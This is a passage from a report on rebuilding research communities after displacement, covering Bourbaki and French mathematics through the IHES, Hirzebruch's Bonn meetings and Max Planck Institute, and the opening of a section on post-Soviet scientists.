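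OSRD gave its contracts to capable laboratories, and some of those places would have prospered anyway. Cold War defence spending later went to many of the same regions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the wartime money. The delayed rise is evidence against the simplest objection, that these places were already pulling ahead, because in that case they should not have fallen back to their pre-war level in 1945.

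According to the NBER summary, the later growth was concentrated in counties that had patented heavily in the same technologies before the war. The contracts seem to have strengthened existing centres more than they created new ones. Courant's department in New York, which was still poor when its war contracts arrived, only partly fits this pattern.

### The four dates for Los Alamos

The refugees were displaced in 1933 or, in the case of the Italians, in 1938. The first scientists reached Los Alamos on 15 March 1943. They had salaries from the start, and laboratory space became available in April and May. Serber's lectures and the planning conferences took place in April. The first test explosion came on 16 July 1945, 28 months after the first scientists arrived. The work went quickly partly because so much of the physics was already done. Serber's lectures already included roughly correct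 estimates of the critical masses.

Los Alamos awarded no degrees, so it has no fourth date of its own from the war years. In July 1946 its managers invited universities from the western half of the country to discuss a plan for doctoral students to do their research at Los Alamos and be examined by their universities. The next generation mostly trained elsewhere. Geoffrey Chew, for example, had worked at Los Alamos as a young man, took his doctorate under Fermi at Chicago in 1948, and was teaching at Berkeley about a year later.

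## French mathematics from the Strasbourg evacuation to the IHES

About ten French mathematicians held their group together with a half-written textbook, a few meetings and many letters while the American army was spending tens of millions of dollars on Los Alamos. They published under the name Nicolas Bourbaki. Several of them taught at the University of Strasbourg, which had to leave the city in September 1939 and spent the war in Clermont-Ferrand, in central France. In the 1950s Bourbaki's members and their students put France among the leading countries in pure mathematics. Two members became the first professors of the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a private institute founded in 1958.

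### The missing generation

Bourbaki's founders had grown up with the effects of the First World War, which killed many students of the École Normale Supérieure, the elite Paris college where most leading French mathematicians trained. According to *The emergence of French statistics* (2009), the school's vice-director, a mathematician, resigned in 1920 because he could no longer face the ghosts of the fallen students. *Galois Got his Gun* (2011) notes that André Weil, Henri Cartan and others who began studying mathematics around 1922 remembered the same ghosts and felt that the dead had left them without guides.

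Borel (1998) explains in *Twenty-Five Years with Nicolas Bourbaki, 1949–1973* that with one generation nearly gone, students had to learn from the one before it, whose leading figures were prominent around 1900 and worked mostly in analysis, the theory behind calculus. The students heard little about the new algebra in Göttingen and Hamburg until some of them went there. As in the German departments after 1933, the loss affected who was available to teach years later.

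Strasbourg was an exception. France had recovered the city from Germany after the First World War, and the government spent heavily to make its university as good as the German one it replaced. Within ten years the university was among the best in the country.

### How Bourbaki worked

In 1934 Cartan and Weil were teaching at Strasbourg. Cartan disliked the standard calculus textbook and kept asking Weil how to present various topics, until Weil suggested that they write a new book with some friends. Audin's *Nicolas Bourbaki, un mathématicien auvergnat ?* describes the first meeting, a lunch for six at a Paris café on 10 December 1934. The minutes record a plan to settle the content of the university calculus course for the next 25 years. In July 1935 the group held a congress of about nine days in the village of Besse, on premises owned by the University of Clermont-Ferrand.

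The members soon decided that calculus needed firmer foundations, and planned six books on subjects such as set theory, algebra and topology, which studies the properties that shapes keep when stretched or bent. The first volume came out in 1939. By Borel's account, five people shaped the group: Cartan, Weil, Jean Dieudonné, Jean Delsarte and Claude Chevalley. All had studied at the École Normale, and in 1935 none was older than 32.

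Borel, a Swiss mathematician who later joined, saw Bourbaki's working method firsthand from about 1950. The group usually met three times a year, twice for a week and once for about two weeks. Members typically spent seven hours a day in session. One of them read a draft chapter aloud, line by line, and anyone could interrupt. Nobody chaired, and the discussion often became a shouting match. A specialist wrote the first draft, but the group might reject it and assign the next version to somebody who knew little about the subject. A chapter could go through six or more drafts. Every member could veto publication, and no author received credit.

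Borel attributes Bourbaki's surprising success in finishing books to its members' commitment and to Dieudonné's extraordinary capacity for work. Dieudonné prepared the final text of about thirty volumes.

The method also trained the members. Dieudonné thought he would have done at most a quarter of the mathematics he did if he hadn't had to write about things he didn't know. New people joined by invitation, and the founders had apparently agreed early on that everyone should leave by fifty. The group ignored this rule until Weil announced his own retirement in 1956, then applied it strictly.

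Bourbaki had no building and hardly any money. Before the Besse congress the members considered whether they could afford to bring a typist, and Audin thinks they probably did not bring one. The project was cheap mainly because universities paid the members' salaries.

### From Strasbourg to Clermont-Ferrand

When war broke out in September 1939, the French authorities evacuated Strasbourg, on the German border. The university had two days to withdraw to Clermont-Ferrand, according to *Mathématiques et Mécanique à Strasbourg entre 1871 et 1939* (2025). Cartan heard about it on 10 September and left the next day. He found that the rector, the head of the university, had already arranged lodgings for new arrivals and got the administration running.

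*Mathématiques à Strasbourg-Clermont-Ferrand (1939-44)* (Audin, 2013) adds that Clermont had recently built spacious premises, perhaps with such an evacuation in mind. Its science faculty was about a third the size of Strasbourg's. The two universities ran their courses and examinations jointly that autumn, and Cartan used Bourbaki's approach in the calculus lectures.

Research took longer to resume because the army had called up many of the staff and students. In February 1940 Cartan wrote that his only mathematical company was Ayzik Gorny, a Polish student who had just finished a thesis and didn't talk much. The staff had brought the most used books from Strasbourg and put the rest into storage.

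Germany defeated France in June 1940 and annexed Alsace, the region around Strasbourg. Clermont lay in the southern zone, which the French government at Vichy still administered. In July the rector and the deans decided to keep the Strasbourg university in Clermont, and Les Chemins de la Mémoire (2013) reports that nearly all the staff and most of the students stayed with it. The Germans demanded the libraries and equipment back, and Vichy gave in. By April 1941 the mathematicians had lost their books, so they bought some new ones and used Clermont's library.

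Mathematicians could often work at home under a blanket, but experimental scientists had lost equipment and faced shortages of gas and electricity, so they suffered more.

The defeat also brought demobilised soldiers, escaped prisoners and teachers who had lost their jobs to Clermont during the winter of 1940–41. Audin names 17 people in the mathematical circle there that year, including Weil, Dieudonné, the topologist Charles Ehresmann and several students. She calls Clermont the largest centre of mathematics in France at the time, but gives no comparable count for Paris. The group was certainly large for a provincial town.

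Bourbaki held congresses in Clermont in December 1940, April 1941 and August 1942. Delsarte came from Nancy, and Cartan, who had moved to the Sorbonne in 1940, came from Paris. Both cities were in the German-occupied zone, so each journey meant taking unreliable trains across a guarded line. In April 1942 the Swiss mathematician Georges de Rham travelled from Geneva to speak at a small meeting of the French Mathematical Society in Clermont.

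### Exclusion, raids and exile

In October 1940 the Vichy government barred Jews from teaching. Georges Cerf, a Strasbourg professor, could no longer give his courses, and Dieudonné took them over. Laurent Schwartz lived for a time on a grant from the national research agency, the CNRS. Colleagues employed Gorny unofficially in the library and paid him from the sale of lecture notes. The authorities arrested him in 1941 and deported him to Auschwitz the next year.

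Jacques Feldbau, a young topologist, had lost his job at a secondary school. In the autumn of 1941 the Academy of Sciences removed his name from a paper he had written with Ehresmann. He then published as Jacques Laboureur ("ploughman"), a play on his German surname that his colleagues easily understood. The Mathematical Society, whose bulletin Cartan edited, printed Laboureur's work and cited Feldbau's earlier articles by journal and page, without naming the author.

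German troops occupied the southern zone in November 1942, which put the evacuated University of Strasbourg, still named after a city Germany had annexed, within their reach. In June 1943, after the Resistance killed two members of the Gestapo, the Germans arrested 38 Strasbourg students at their residence. Ten of them, including Feldbau, died after being deported. On 25 November, German airmen raided the university on the weekday when most students came to lectures. They murdered a professor and arrested nearly 300 people. About two thirds of those arrested, including four mathematicians, later went free. Thirteen members of the university arrested that day died in the camps.

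Audin asks whether it was wise to house so many Strasbourg students in one building, or to keep the university going no matter what. Staying together had preserved the university's courses and research, but had also made its members easy to find.

Weil spent most of these years elsewhere. He had gone to northern Europe in 1939 to avoid military service, and the French authorities brought him back and imprisoned him. While awaiting trial in Rouen, he suggested an internal newsletter to tell Bourbaki's scattered members what the others were doing. He spent part of the winter of 1940–41 in Clermont, but the university had dismissed him for evading service, and he left for the United States. He taught in São Paulo from January 1945 to the autumn of 1947 and then in Chicago. *Constructing projective modules* (2024) describes his letters to Cartan as something of a bridge to the mathematical world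 outside France.

None of Bourbaki's members died in the war or became a prisoner. Audin calls this luck, and it matters when judging how well the group's design worked, because a raid during one of the congresses could have ended the project.

### Nancy, Paris and the first outside money

Delsarte had taught at Nancy since 1927 and was dean of science there by 1947. He recruited Dieudonné, who first came in 1937, then Schwartz in 1945 and the 25-year-old Roger Godement in 1946. Nancy also housed Bourbaki's secretariat. Jackson writes in *Comme Appelé du Néant* that Nancy was one of the strongest mathematical centres in France by the late 1940s, and that its professors had more time for students than those in Paris.

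The Rockefeller Foundation gave the CNRS $250,000 for laboratory equipment and $100,000 for conferences. The conference grant was meant to restore contact with scientists abroad and paid for foreign guests' travel and lodging. Paumier, in *Laurent Schwartz (1915-2002) et le colloque d'analyse harmonique de Nancy*, counts 55 of these conferences, including 12 on mathematics or theoretical physics and 20 outside Paris.

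The first mathematical meeting took place in Nancy in June 1947, with 18 invited participants, about half of them from abroad. Delsarte wanted foreigners to get to know Schwartz and Godement. The foundation that paid for the foreign guests had refused to help Schwartz leave France six years earlier. Schwartz had a whole morning to explain how his theory of distributions could work with Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal down into simple waves. Some distributions grow too fast for the method, so he defined a class that grows slowly enough. After the meeting he began to travel widely, and his theory became known abroad.

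Two seminars in Paris gave younger mathematicians regular contact with new work. Cartan's seminar at the École Normale took a single theme each year and published its lectures. In 1948–49 the theme was algebraic topology and sheaves, a recent idea of Jean Leray's for tracking how information about small parts of a space fits together over the whole. Nobody else in France was teaching these subjects. The Bourbaki seminar began in 1948 and, unlike the congresses, was public. It met three times a year, each time with six lectures on recent research, often by people other than the speaker. According to MacTutor's *Bourbaki*, publication of the treatise resumed in 1947 after a gap of five years.

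The CNRS could also pay people who had no university post. Borel came to Paris in 1949 on one of its fellowships, under an exchange with his institute in Zurich. Alexander Grothendieck, the stateless son of an anarchist murdered at Auschwitz, had CNRS support from 1950.

Grothendieck had studied in Montpellier, where his calculus teacher told him that Lebesgue had solved the last problems in mathematics decades before. Grothendieck worked out much of Lebesgue's theory of length, area and volume by himself. In the autumn of 1948 he joined Cartan's seminar, found it hard to follow, and moved to Nancy a year later. Dieudonné and Schwartz gave him a set of problems they had been unable to solve, and he solved them all within months. By 1953 he had six papers that could each have served as a doctoral thesis.

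Grothendieck still had no permanent job. Foreigners rarely got one in France, and he refused to become a citizen because that would have meant military service. He spent two years in São Paulo and one in Kansas before returning to a CNRS post in 1956.

### A private institute

Léon Motchane, a Russian-born businessman, had completed a doctorate in mathematics at 54. He admired the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Robert Oppenheimer then directed, and wanted something similar in France. At the founding meeting on 27 June 1958, he said he wanted to "stem the French haemorrhage to the United States", according to Paumier's article for the IHES on Motchane and Oppenheimer. Companies including Renault provided the first money.

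Dieudonné, then working in Illinois, agreed to come. According to IHES's *Jean Dieudonné, permanent professor between 1958 and 1964*, he also persuaded Motchane to hire Grothendieck. The institute thus brought Dieudonné back to France and gave a permanent post to Grothendieck, whom the universities had found difficult to employ.

According to *The IHÉS at Forty* (Jackson, 1999), the institute's two professors at first worked at home and held seminars in a borrowed room in Paris or at nearby universities. In 1962 the institute moved to an estate at Bures-sur-Yvette, just outside the city. It was a visitor institute from the beginning, and its early guests included Weil and the British mathematician Michael Atiyah.

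Private money let Motchane choose people freely, but it was unreliable. Some sponsors asked for more influence over research and withdrew when he refused. *IHÉS, la preuve par 50* (Bourguignon, 2008) dates the French state's first support to 1965. The institute's finances stayed precarious until the early 1970s.

Some university professors also objected to losing colleagues. When Motchane offered the physicist Louis Michel a permanent post in 1961, the physicist Maurice Lévy called the move "shocking and immoral" and said that Cartan and Schwartz agreed with him. Michel accepted anyway and argued that the institute and the universities could cooperate.

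### What Grothendieck's seminar produced

Grothendieck worked in algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. For real numbers, x² + y² = 1 describes a circle. We can also solve the equation using only the remainders after division by 5, which are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It then has exactly four solutions: (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 0) and (4, 0). For example, (0, 4) is a solution because 0² + 4² = 16, which leaves a remainder of 1.

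In 1949 Weil conjectured that, for a large class of equations, the number of solutions in finite systems like this one is closely related to the shape the same equations define for complex numbers, including how many holes it has. To prove this, mathematicians needed a way to describe holes in what looked like a set of separate points.

Grothendieck already had a reputation for recasting old problems, partly from lectures he gave in Bonn in 1957. At the IHES he rebuilt algebraic geometry on schemes. A scheme is, roughly, a space constructed from the equations themselves, without first choosing which kind of number x and y are, so the circle and the four points come from the same scheme. Grothendieck and Dieudonné published the first part of a treatise on schemes in 1960, and the seminar's notes began with the 1960–61 sessions. Over the next few years Grothendieck, the American Michael Artin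 and others developed étale cohomology, a method of detecting the equivalent of holes in a scheme.

The treatise and the seminar notes eventually ran to about 10,000 pages. According to Schneps's *A mathematician's life*, Pierre Deligne came to the seminar in 1967. He later proved the last of Weil's conjectures. Bourbaki had also helped directly by agreeing with Grothendieck that its volumes on commutative algebra would stop where his treatise began.

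Grothendieck resigned from the IHES in 1970, partly because it accepted some military money. Unlike the German departments that lost leading researchers after 1933, the institute could appoint his most gifted follower at once, and it made Deligne, then 26, a permanent professor that year. It also still had René Thom, a topologist with very different interests.

### Whether a text and a seminar can replace a place

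The wartime congresses are good evidence that a shared project can hold a group together. Strasbourg's professors kept seeing each other because their university had moved them to Clermont, but that doesn't explain why Cartan and Delsarte crossed occupied France to spend a few days arguing about algebra. The group had a text to finish, and its members could work on it alone between meetings, without a laboratory.

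The group depended on institutions and money as well as on the text. Strasbourg's university in exile provided salaries, rooms and students, and its colleagues found money for people whom Vichy had excluded. After the war, Delsarte's appointments, the CNRS and the Rockefeller Foundation allowed the group to grow. Cartan's seminar was important to the students who attended it, but it also benefited from meeting at a college that already attracted many of the best young mathematicians in France.

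Paris remained the centre of French mathematics throughout. Audin writes that Bourbaki's founders saw their provincial posts as stepping stones to the Sorbonne, so Nancy's great period was short. Schwartz and Dieudonné left in 1952 and Godement in 1955. Strasbourg did better at rebuilding at home, and in 1966 its mathematics institute became the first laboratory associated with the CNRS. The IHES chose a site close to Paris, and Bourguignon counts the nearby concentration of mathematicians among its attractions.

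The École Normale also gave Bourbaki's founders the same teachers and a chance to judge one another's ability before they started. Most displaced groups would have to build that familiarity. Grothendieck got in as an outsider, but he first had to persuade a scholarship official to send him to Paris, and another student of his ability might have stayed in Montpellier.

### The fields that Bourbaki neglected

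Bourbaki's influence put mathematicians with other interests at a disadvantage. Borel admits that the climate in Paris in the 1950s did not favour them, though he adds that the group never forced anyone to work in its way. That is a fair defence of the members' conduct, but students still choose subjects according to which professors are admired and which seminars are exciting.

Bourbaki's volumes on integration, for example, concentrated on a type of space that did not meet the needs of probability theory, and the group later added a chapter to correct this. Jackson also notes that differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, became somewhat unfashionable in France. She cites the British mathematician Miles Reid's complaint that a personality cult around Grothendieck led many people to elaborate his theories without applying them to important problems.

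Bourbaki did not completely shut these fields out. The Nancy meeting included two probabilists, the CNRS held a conference on probability in Lyon in 1948, and the IHES hired Thom, whose loose, intuitive style was the opposite of Grothendieck's. Some important ideas also came from outside the group. Bourbaki had excluded Leray in 1935, but his sheaves became one of its members' most useful tools.

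Unanimous decisions also became harder to reach once the basic books were finished. In 1957 Grothendieck proposed an enormous new set of foundations, while others wanted to move on to particular subjects. The argument stalled part of the work for about a year, and Borel thinks the group never fully regained its momentum.

### The four dates for Clermont, Nancy and the IHES

| | Strasbourg at Clermont | Nancy | IHES |
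|---|---|---|---|
| Break or arrival | September 1939 | German occupation, 1940; Schwartz arrived in 1945 | Founded June 1958 |
| First paid posts and workplace | Autumn 1939, in Clermont's buildings | 1945, in the existing faculty | First professors in post by 1959; own site in 1962 |
| First regular seminar or notable result | Bourbaki congress, December 1940 | International meeting, June 1947 | First part of the treatise on schemes, 1960 |
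| First locally trained researcher in a post | 1945 at the latest | 1954 at the latest | 1970 at the latest |

The researchers in the last row are Schwartz, Jacques-Louis Lions and Deligne. Schwartz defended his thesis in January 1943 while living near Clermont, but he had already studied at the École Normale, so the six years from evacuation to post make Clermont look faster at training researchers than it was. Lions is the clearest case of local training, since he was Schwartz's student at Nancy and joined its staff in 1954. The IHES awarded no degrees, and the date given for it is probably too late, since Grothendieck had doctoral students before Deligne arrived. The first was Michel Demazure, according to the University of Montpellier's *In Search of Alexandre Grothendieck*.

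## Bonn: from a yearly meeting to a Max Planck Institute

Mathematicians in Bonn rebuilt their field at home, in a country whose government had driven out many of its best researchers. Most of those researchers never came back. The university's losses included Felix Hausdorff, who killed himself with his wife in 1942 to escape deportation, and Otto Toeplitz, who left for Palestine in 1939 and died there a year later. Friedrich Hirzebruch, who did most to make Bonn an international centre, was five years old when the government began dismissing researchers. He became a professor there in 1956 and started a yearly meeting in 1957, but did not get the research institute he wanted until the 1980s.

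### From Münster to Princeton

Hirzebruch began his studies at Münster in December 1945, five months after leaving a prisoner-of-war camp. *Life and Work of Friedrich Hirzebruch* (Zagier, 2015) describes a university in ruins, where mathematicians at first had the only usable lecture hall for one day every three weeks, and by the following autumn had it every week.

Catching up with new ideas took longer. In 1948 Hirzebruch signed up for three weeks of farm work in Switzerland, at 14 hours a day, because the scheme let him spend a fourth week anywhere in the country. His teacher Heinrich Behnke had written ahead to Heinz Hopf, a German topologist who had moved to Zurich before the Nazis took power. Hopf put Hirzebruch up in his house and introduced him to recent work in topology. Hirzebruch studied in Zurich from 1949 to 1950 and wrote his thesis there.

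After two years as an assistant in Erlangen, Hirzebruch went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 1952 to 1954. He worked with Donald Spencer and Kunihiko Kodaira every day from nine to five. According to the Simons Foundation's *Friedrich Hirzebruch*, he learned several methods that were still unknown in Germany, including sheaves and Thom's cobordism, a way of classifying spaces by what they can form the boundary of. Many of these ideas came from France, but in Princeton he could learn them from people who were using them in their current research.

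With these methods he extended a nineteenth-century result, the Riemann–Roch theorem. The original theorem counts the functions on a surface that become infinite only at chosen points, and only to a limited degree. If the permitted degrees add up to d, and d is large enough, then:

number of independent functions = d + 1 − g

Here g is the number of holes in the surface, which is 0 for a sphere. If a function on the sphere may become infinite at one point, to degree 2 at most, the formula gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 independent functions: 1, x and x². All other permitted functions are combinations of these. A doughnut has one hole, so the same limit allows only two independent functions. The shape of a surface therefore restricts the functions that can exist on it.

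Kodaira had proved a version for three-dimensional shapes and was working upwards one dimension at a time when Hirzebruch proved it for every dimension. The proof built on another of Hirzebruch's results, the signature theorem. He had already guessed that theorem when he found a new note by René Thom in the Princeton library that gave him what he needed to prove it.

At Princeton, Hirzebruch also made friends who would later come to Bonn, and found a model for a visitor institute. Hermann Weyl, who had left Göttingen in 1933, befriended him and took a close interest in his work. The emigrants thus helped German mathematics recover even when they didn't return to Germany.

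### The chair in Bonn

In 1955 the University of Bonn invited Hirzebruch to give a lecture, and he was surprised to see physicists and biologists in the audience, who had come to assess him for a chair. Some of the faculty thought he was much too young, until a colleague replied that he would get older. Several people in Princeton urged him to stay in America, including the emigrant Emil Artin, who later moved back to Germany.

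Hirzebruch took up the chair in 1956, at 28, although Bonn had no great reputation in mathematics. His wife preferred to raise their children in Germany, and he wanted to help restore the country's mathematics and its good name.

As a young professor he gave a lecture at another German university, which had warned him that its level was not very high. To be safe, he spent most of the hour on the sphere, explaining that it consists of the complex numbers and one extra point at infinity. After a long silence, his host asked whether this point really existed.

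Conditions abroad were more favourable after the Second World War than after the First, when the boycott of German scientists lasted for years. Atiyah and Zagier's *Friedrich Hirzebruch (1927–2012)* gives much of the credit to French mathematicians led by Henri Cartan, who quickly renewed old friendships and welcomed Behnke's group in Münster. Hirzebruch could therefore invite people from Paris who already wanted to work with Germans.

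### How the Arbeitstagung worked

In 1957 the rector of the university gave Hirzebruch 1,000 marks for a conference, which Hirzebruch called the Arbeitstagung, or "working meeting". The six participants, who met from 13 to 20 July, were Hirzebruch, Hans Grauert, Michael Atiyah from Britain, Nicolaas Kuiper from the Netherlands, Jacques Tits from Belgium and Alexander Grothendieck from France.

Participants at the Bonn meeting decided who would speak, on what and how often only after they had arrived. At a normal conference, the organisers fix the programme months ahead, so a result from last month has to wait for the next conference. In Bonn, a new result could take up much of the week, as Grothendieck's did in 1957, when he lectured for 12 hours.

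Later meetings were much larger, sometimes with more than 250 participants, but Hirzebruch kept the principle. Only the opening lecture was fixed in advance, and Atiyah nearly always gave it. At three open discussions during the week, participants shouted out suggestions, each naming a speaker and a topic, and Hirzebruch wrote them on the board. The person named was not allowed to refuse or change the topic. Speakers had a day or two to prepare, sometimes for a talk on someone else's work.

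The choice of speakers at the meeting was less democratic than it looked. Hirzebruch collected suggestions from colleagues in the month before, and occasionally pretended not to hear one he didn't like. Atiyah told the Simons Foundation that it was all "carefully stage-managed". That was probably an advantage, since a crowd of 250 choosing freely might well have picked the most famous names every time. Some people still resented the choices.

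Students could hear about the newest work alongside the people who had done it, and talk to them on the yearly boat trip along the Rhine. By the third year Hirzebruch simply announced the meeting, and anybody could come. Atiyah sent his graduate students, including Simon Donaldson, who first became known to many mathematicians there.

According to Egbert Brieskorn, one of Hirzebruch's students, half of the mathematicians who won a Fields Medal between 1950 and 1990 lectured at the meetings. The medal is the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. Brieskorn's figure shows how good the speakers were, but Bonn can't take credit for that, since several had done their prize-winning work elsewhere before they came.

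### From Grothendieck's lectures to K-theory

In 1957 Grothendieck spoke about his own generalisation of Hirzebruch's theorem. It extended the theorem from single shapes to mappings of one shape onto another.

His method used vector bundles, which attach a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent to every point of a space. For example, attaching a line to each point of a circle can produce a cylinder, or a Möbius strip if the lines make a half turn on the way round. Grothendieck devised a system, later called K-theory, for adding and subtracting bundles almost like numbers.

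Atiyah and Hirzebruch carried this system over from algebraic geometry to topology, where the spaces need not come from equations. They also needed Raoul Bott's theorem that certain measurements of symmetry repeat in a regular cycle. Bott lectured on the year-old theorem at the second Arbeitstagung, in 1958, where the participants hadn't heard of it. At a congress later that year, Atiyah told Hirzebruch about a consequence of Grothendieck's method, and their discussion led them toward the new theory.

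Atiyah and Hirzebruch developed most of topological K-theory in 1959, when both had a free term in Princeton, and published eight joint papers by 1962. The British topologist Frank Adams soon used K-theory to prove a limit on how many independent fields of arrows can lie smoothly on a sphere of a given dimension. At the 1962 meeting, Atiyah presented the index theorem, which he and Isadore Singer were still working out. It includes Hirzebruch's two theorems as special cases.

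A week in Bonn was only partly responsible for this. Atiyah and Hirzebruch had known each other since 1954 and would probably have heard of Grothendieck's work anyway. But the meetings brought two of the main ingredients to the same small group within a year. Atiyah and Hirzebruch then needed months together without other duties to turn them into a theory, and Princeton could offer that time when Bonn could not.

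### The plan that failed in 1960

Hirzebruch had wanted a German version of the Princeton institute since 1955. His first opportunity came in 1958, when the European Atomic Energy Community was considering a European institute for mathematics. That July he learned that the IHES had opened near Paris with some of the community's money, and he gave up on the European plan at once.

The same month, he proposed turning Oberwolfach, a conference centre in the Black Forest, into a full research institute. Officials liked the idea, and it grew into a plan for a new institute of the Max Planck Society, which runs much of Germany's research outside the universities. Conferences would take place in Oberwolfach, and guests and their families would live in Freiburg. The institute would have Hirzebruch as director and about 15 places for visitors. The society's senate approved the project on 6 January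 1960.

The society then asked mathematicians at home and abroad for their opinions, and two objected. Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading number theorist, thought Hirzebruch's field was a passing fashion. Richard Courant, who had stepped down as director of his New York institute in 1958, admired Hirzebruch but thought it would be a crime to rob students of such a lecturer. He also opposed mathematical institutes outside universities. In November the society turned the plan down. Zagier considers Courant's report the more damaging, and adds that the society was unsure how to run an institute built around visitors rather than laboratories.

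Zagier, Hirzebruch's student and later a director of the Bonn institute, says both men objected for the wrong reasons. Siegel's prediction was wrong. Courant had a better case, because his own department had grown by keeping research and teaching together. Hirzebruch had promised to continue teaching a full load, but Freiburg is a long way from Bonn, and Bonn might have lost its best teacher under the plan.

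He stayed there because of the refusal. During his years at the university, the number of full professors of mathematics rose from three to six. Tits came in 1964, Wilhelm Klingenberg in 1966 and Günter Harder in 1969.

### Paying for guests

Until 1969, the Arbeitstagung and a few guest professorships had to substitute for an institute. That year the German Research Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research, began funding collaborative research centres (Sonderforschungsbereiche). Hirzebruch presented Bonn's application for one mathematics centre, and Bonn received two, one for pure and one for applied mathematics.

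The pure mathematics centre, which he led, could pay for long visits as well as the yearly week-long meeting. Its flexible rules were especially useful to Japanese mathematicians, who could spend only two years of their careers abroad. Moving a family for a few months made little sense, so they preferred to take both years at once, and few other places could invite them for that long. Kenji Ueno, who first came in 1972, recalled that Japanese researchers then had very few ways to work abroad.

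But a collaborative research centre normally lasted six or nine years, and never more than 15. In 1977 or 1978 Hirzebruch approached the Max Planck Society again. Its president was now Reimar Lüst, who in 1955 had heard him praise the Princeton institute. Hirzebruch set out the plan in a three-and-a-half-page letter.

This time he had a working guest programme to show, and he had kept up his university teaching throughout. The costs would also be modest because the society would not need a large permanent staff. The two funders shared the cost of the visitors for three years, with the research centre paying 75 percent in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third, so the programme never had to stop.

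Sources date the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics to different years because its founding took several steps. The Max Planck Society's senate decided to found it in 1980, the year the institute gives for its founding. A review of Schappacher's *Max-Planck-Institut für Mathematik* (1985) puts the official start in 1981 and the end of the transfer in 1985. The inauguration was on 24 June 1982.

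### A visitor institute and its limits

The institute began with Hirzebruch as its only full-time permanent member. Zagier held a half-time post and spent the rest of the year in Maryland, and Harder was an external member. Most of the guests were young researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. When Hirzebruch retired in 1995, the institute still had only five permanent members. In a 2006 article, he reported counting 79 researchers of 24 nationalities there on a random day.

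Because it has so few permanent posts, the institute can take up new subjects without waiting for anyone to retire. It can also host far more people than it could employ permanently. But guests have to find their next job elsewhere, so an institute like this is a poor refuge for people who have lost the job they would have gone back to.

Hirzebruch faced that problem after German reunification. The Karl Weierstrass Institute in East Berlin employed nearly 200 mathematicians. Many held permanent research posts of a kind that hardly existed in the West, and they suddenly lost that security. A visitor programme alone could not have absorbed them. For a long time Hirzebruch travelled to Berlin almost every week to help them. Some found professorships, and others went into schools or industry. The Max Planck Society also paid for 28 working groups in various fields for five years and attached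 them to universities, hoping that the universities would later keep them. Atiyah and Zagier write that most of the mathematicians found at least a provisional post, but some remained jobless.

The institute also depended on the university for students. Hirzebruch supervised 52 doctorates, and he liked to teach the same undergraduates for several years in a row. His graduate students ran their own seminars on difficult subjects, in which each student learned one part and explained it to the rest. Matthias Kreck finished his doctorate in 1972 and left to study theology. Hirzebruch offered him an assistant's post that required no research, and Kreck gradually returned to mathematics and became a professor in Wuppertal. A one-year guest could hardly have given a student that kind of attention.

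### What was already working by 1960

Mathematicians were presenting important work in Bonn long before the decision to found the institute, which came twenty-four years after Hirzebruch's appointment. The Max Planck Institute for Mathematics' *Arbeitstagungen Programme 1957 2005* records that in 1960, the meeting's fourth year, Stephen Smale gave two lectures on the Poincaré conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture is that a space with certain basic properties of a sphere must be a sphere, and Smale announced his proof that year. Michel Kervaire also presented a manifold, a higher-dimensional relative of a surface, that cannot be made smooth. Both results were among the most important in topology at the time.

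But most of the speakers came from abroad. By 1960 leading mathematicians were meeting in Bonn and a few students could learn from them, but the department was still small and there was no money for long visits. Bonn became strong in its own right during the 1960s, as new professors arrived and Hirzebruch's students finished their doctorates. The institute made an existing centre larger and more secure.

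### Hirzebruch, the boom and Oberwolfach

West Germany was growing rich in these years and spent much more on science. Balcar (2020) describes an enormous expansion of the Max Planck Society from 1955, when it had 38 institutes and research units, to 1972. The country was also founding universities. Hirzebruch (2009) recalled in *Mathematik an der Universität Bielefeld* that he worked intensively on the plans for one of them from 1965 to 1969. The new universities needed professors, which made it much easier for his students to find posts.

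The boom explains less about why the centre was in Bonn, since every West German university could benefit from it and the Max Planck Society rejected Hirzebruch's first plan while its budget was rising. Hirzebruch had contacts in Princeton and Paris that few other German professors of his age could match, and he stayed in Bonn despite many offers from elsewhere. Tits and others came largely because of him. This fits Waldinger's view that leading scientists attract other good ones, which he uses to explain the lasting damage in German departments, though in Bonn the effect helped the department.

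The institute at Oberwolfach also helped reconnect German mathematics with the rest of the world. It was founded in 1944 and lay in the French zone after the war. Remmert (2020) argues in *L’institut Oberwolfach dans la zone française d’occupation* that its dealings with the French were crucial to its new identity. Cartan lectured there in November 1946, more than ten years before the first Arbeitstagung. In June 1954 Reinhold Baer, an algebraist who had left Germany in 1933, led a conference there on group theory and geometry, the first in a regular series. Oberwolfach restored contact earlier than Bonn and in more subjects, but it had no students of its own, and its guests went home after a week or two. Bonn's advantage was that visitors could discuss ideas with people who would still be working on them there the following year.

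The institute also survived the retirement of its founder, Hirzebruch. None of the four remaining members felt able to replace him, so they shared the directorship and took turns managing the institute. Other directors have since replaced all four. The Arbeitstagung continued too, usually every two years.

### The four dates for Bonn

The break came with the dismissals of April 1933. Bonn kept some mathematicians and a workplace through the Nazi years, so the first paid post of the new group was Hirzebruch's chair in 1956. The first Arbeitstagung followed in July 1957. Klaus Jänich, one of Hirzebruch's doctoral students, received an offer from the new university in Regensburg in about 1969, though earlier students may have found posts before him. Bonn therefore held a notable meeting one year after Hirzebruch arrived and placed a locally trained researcher after at most about 13. These steps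 took 24 and about 36 years if counted from the dismissals, which is how this report counts for other communities that rebuilt at home.

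## Scientists leaving the former Soviet Union after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, its scientists had no partner like West Germany, which had money to help East Berlin's mathematicians after they lost their posts. Most Soviet scientists still had a job title and a laboratory, but their salaries often no longer covered basic needs. They could emigrate, find other work or try to carry on.

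### Salaries and borders

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27 percent of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America. The Soviet government funded basic research mainly through block grants to the Academy of Sciences, which *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as a network of several hundred institutes. Individual scientists had no competitive grants to apply for, so they had no other source of funding when the block grants shrank.

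Some scientists Ganguli interviewed remembered earning $7 a month. Others received no pay for a time. Laboratories ran short of supplies, and some intermittently lost water and telephone service. Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 6.5 percent in the Academy, 31 percent in industrial research and 35 percent in higher education. Dezhina and Graham (2002) write that many leading scientists took top positions abroad, while thousands of others left science.

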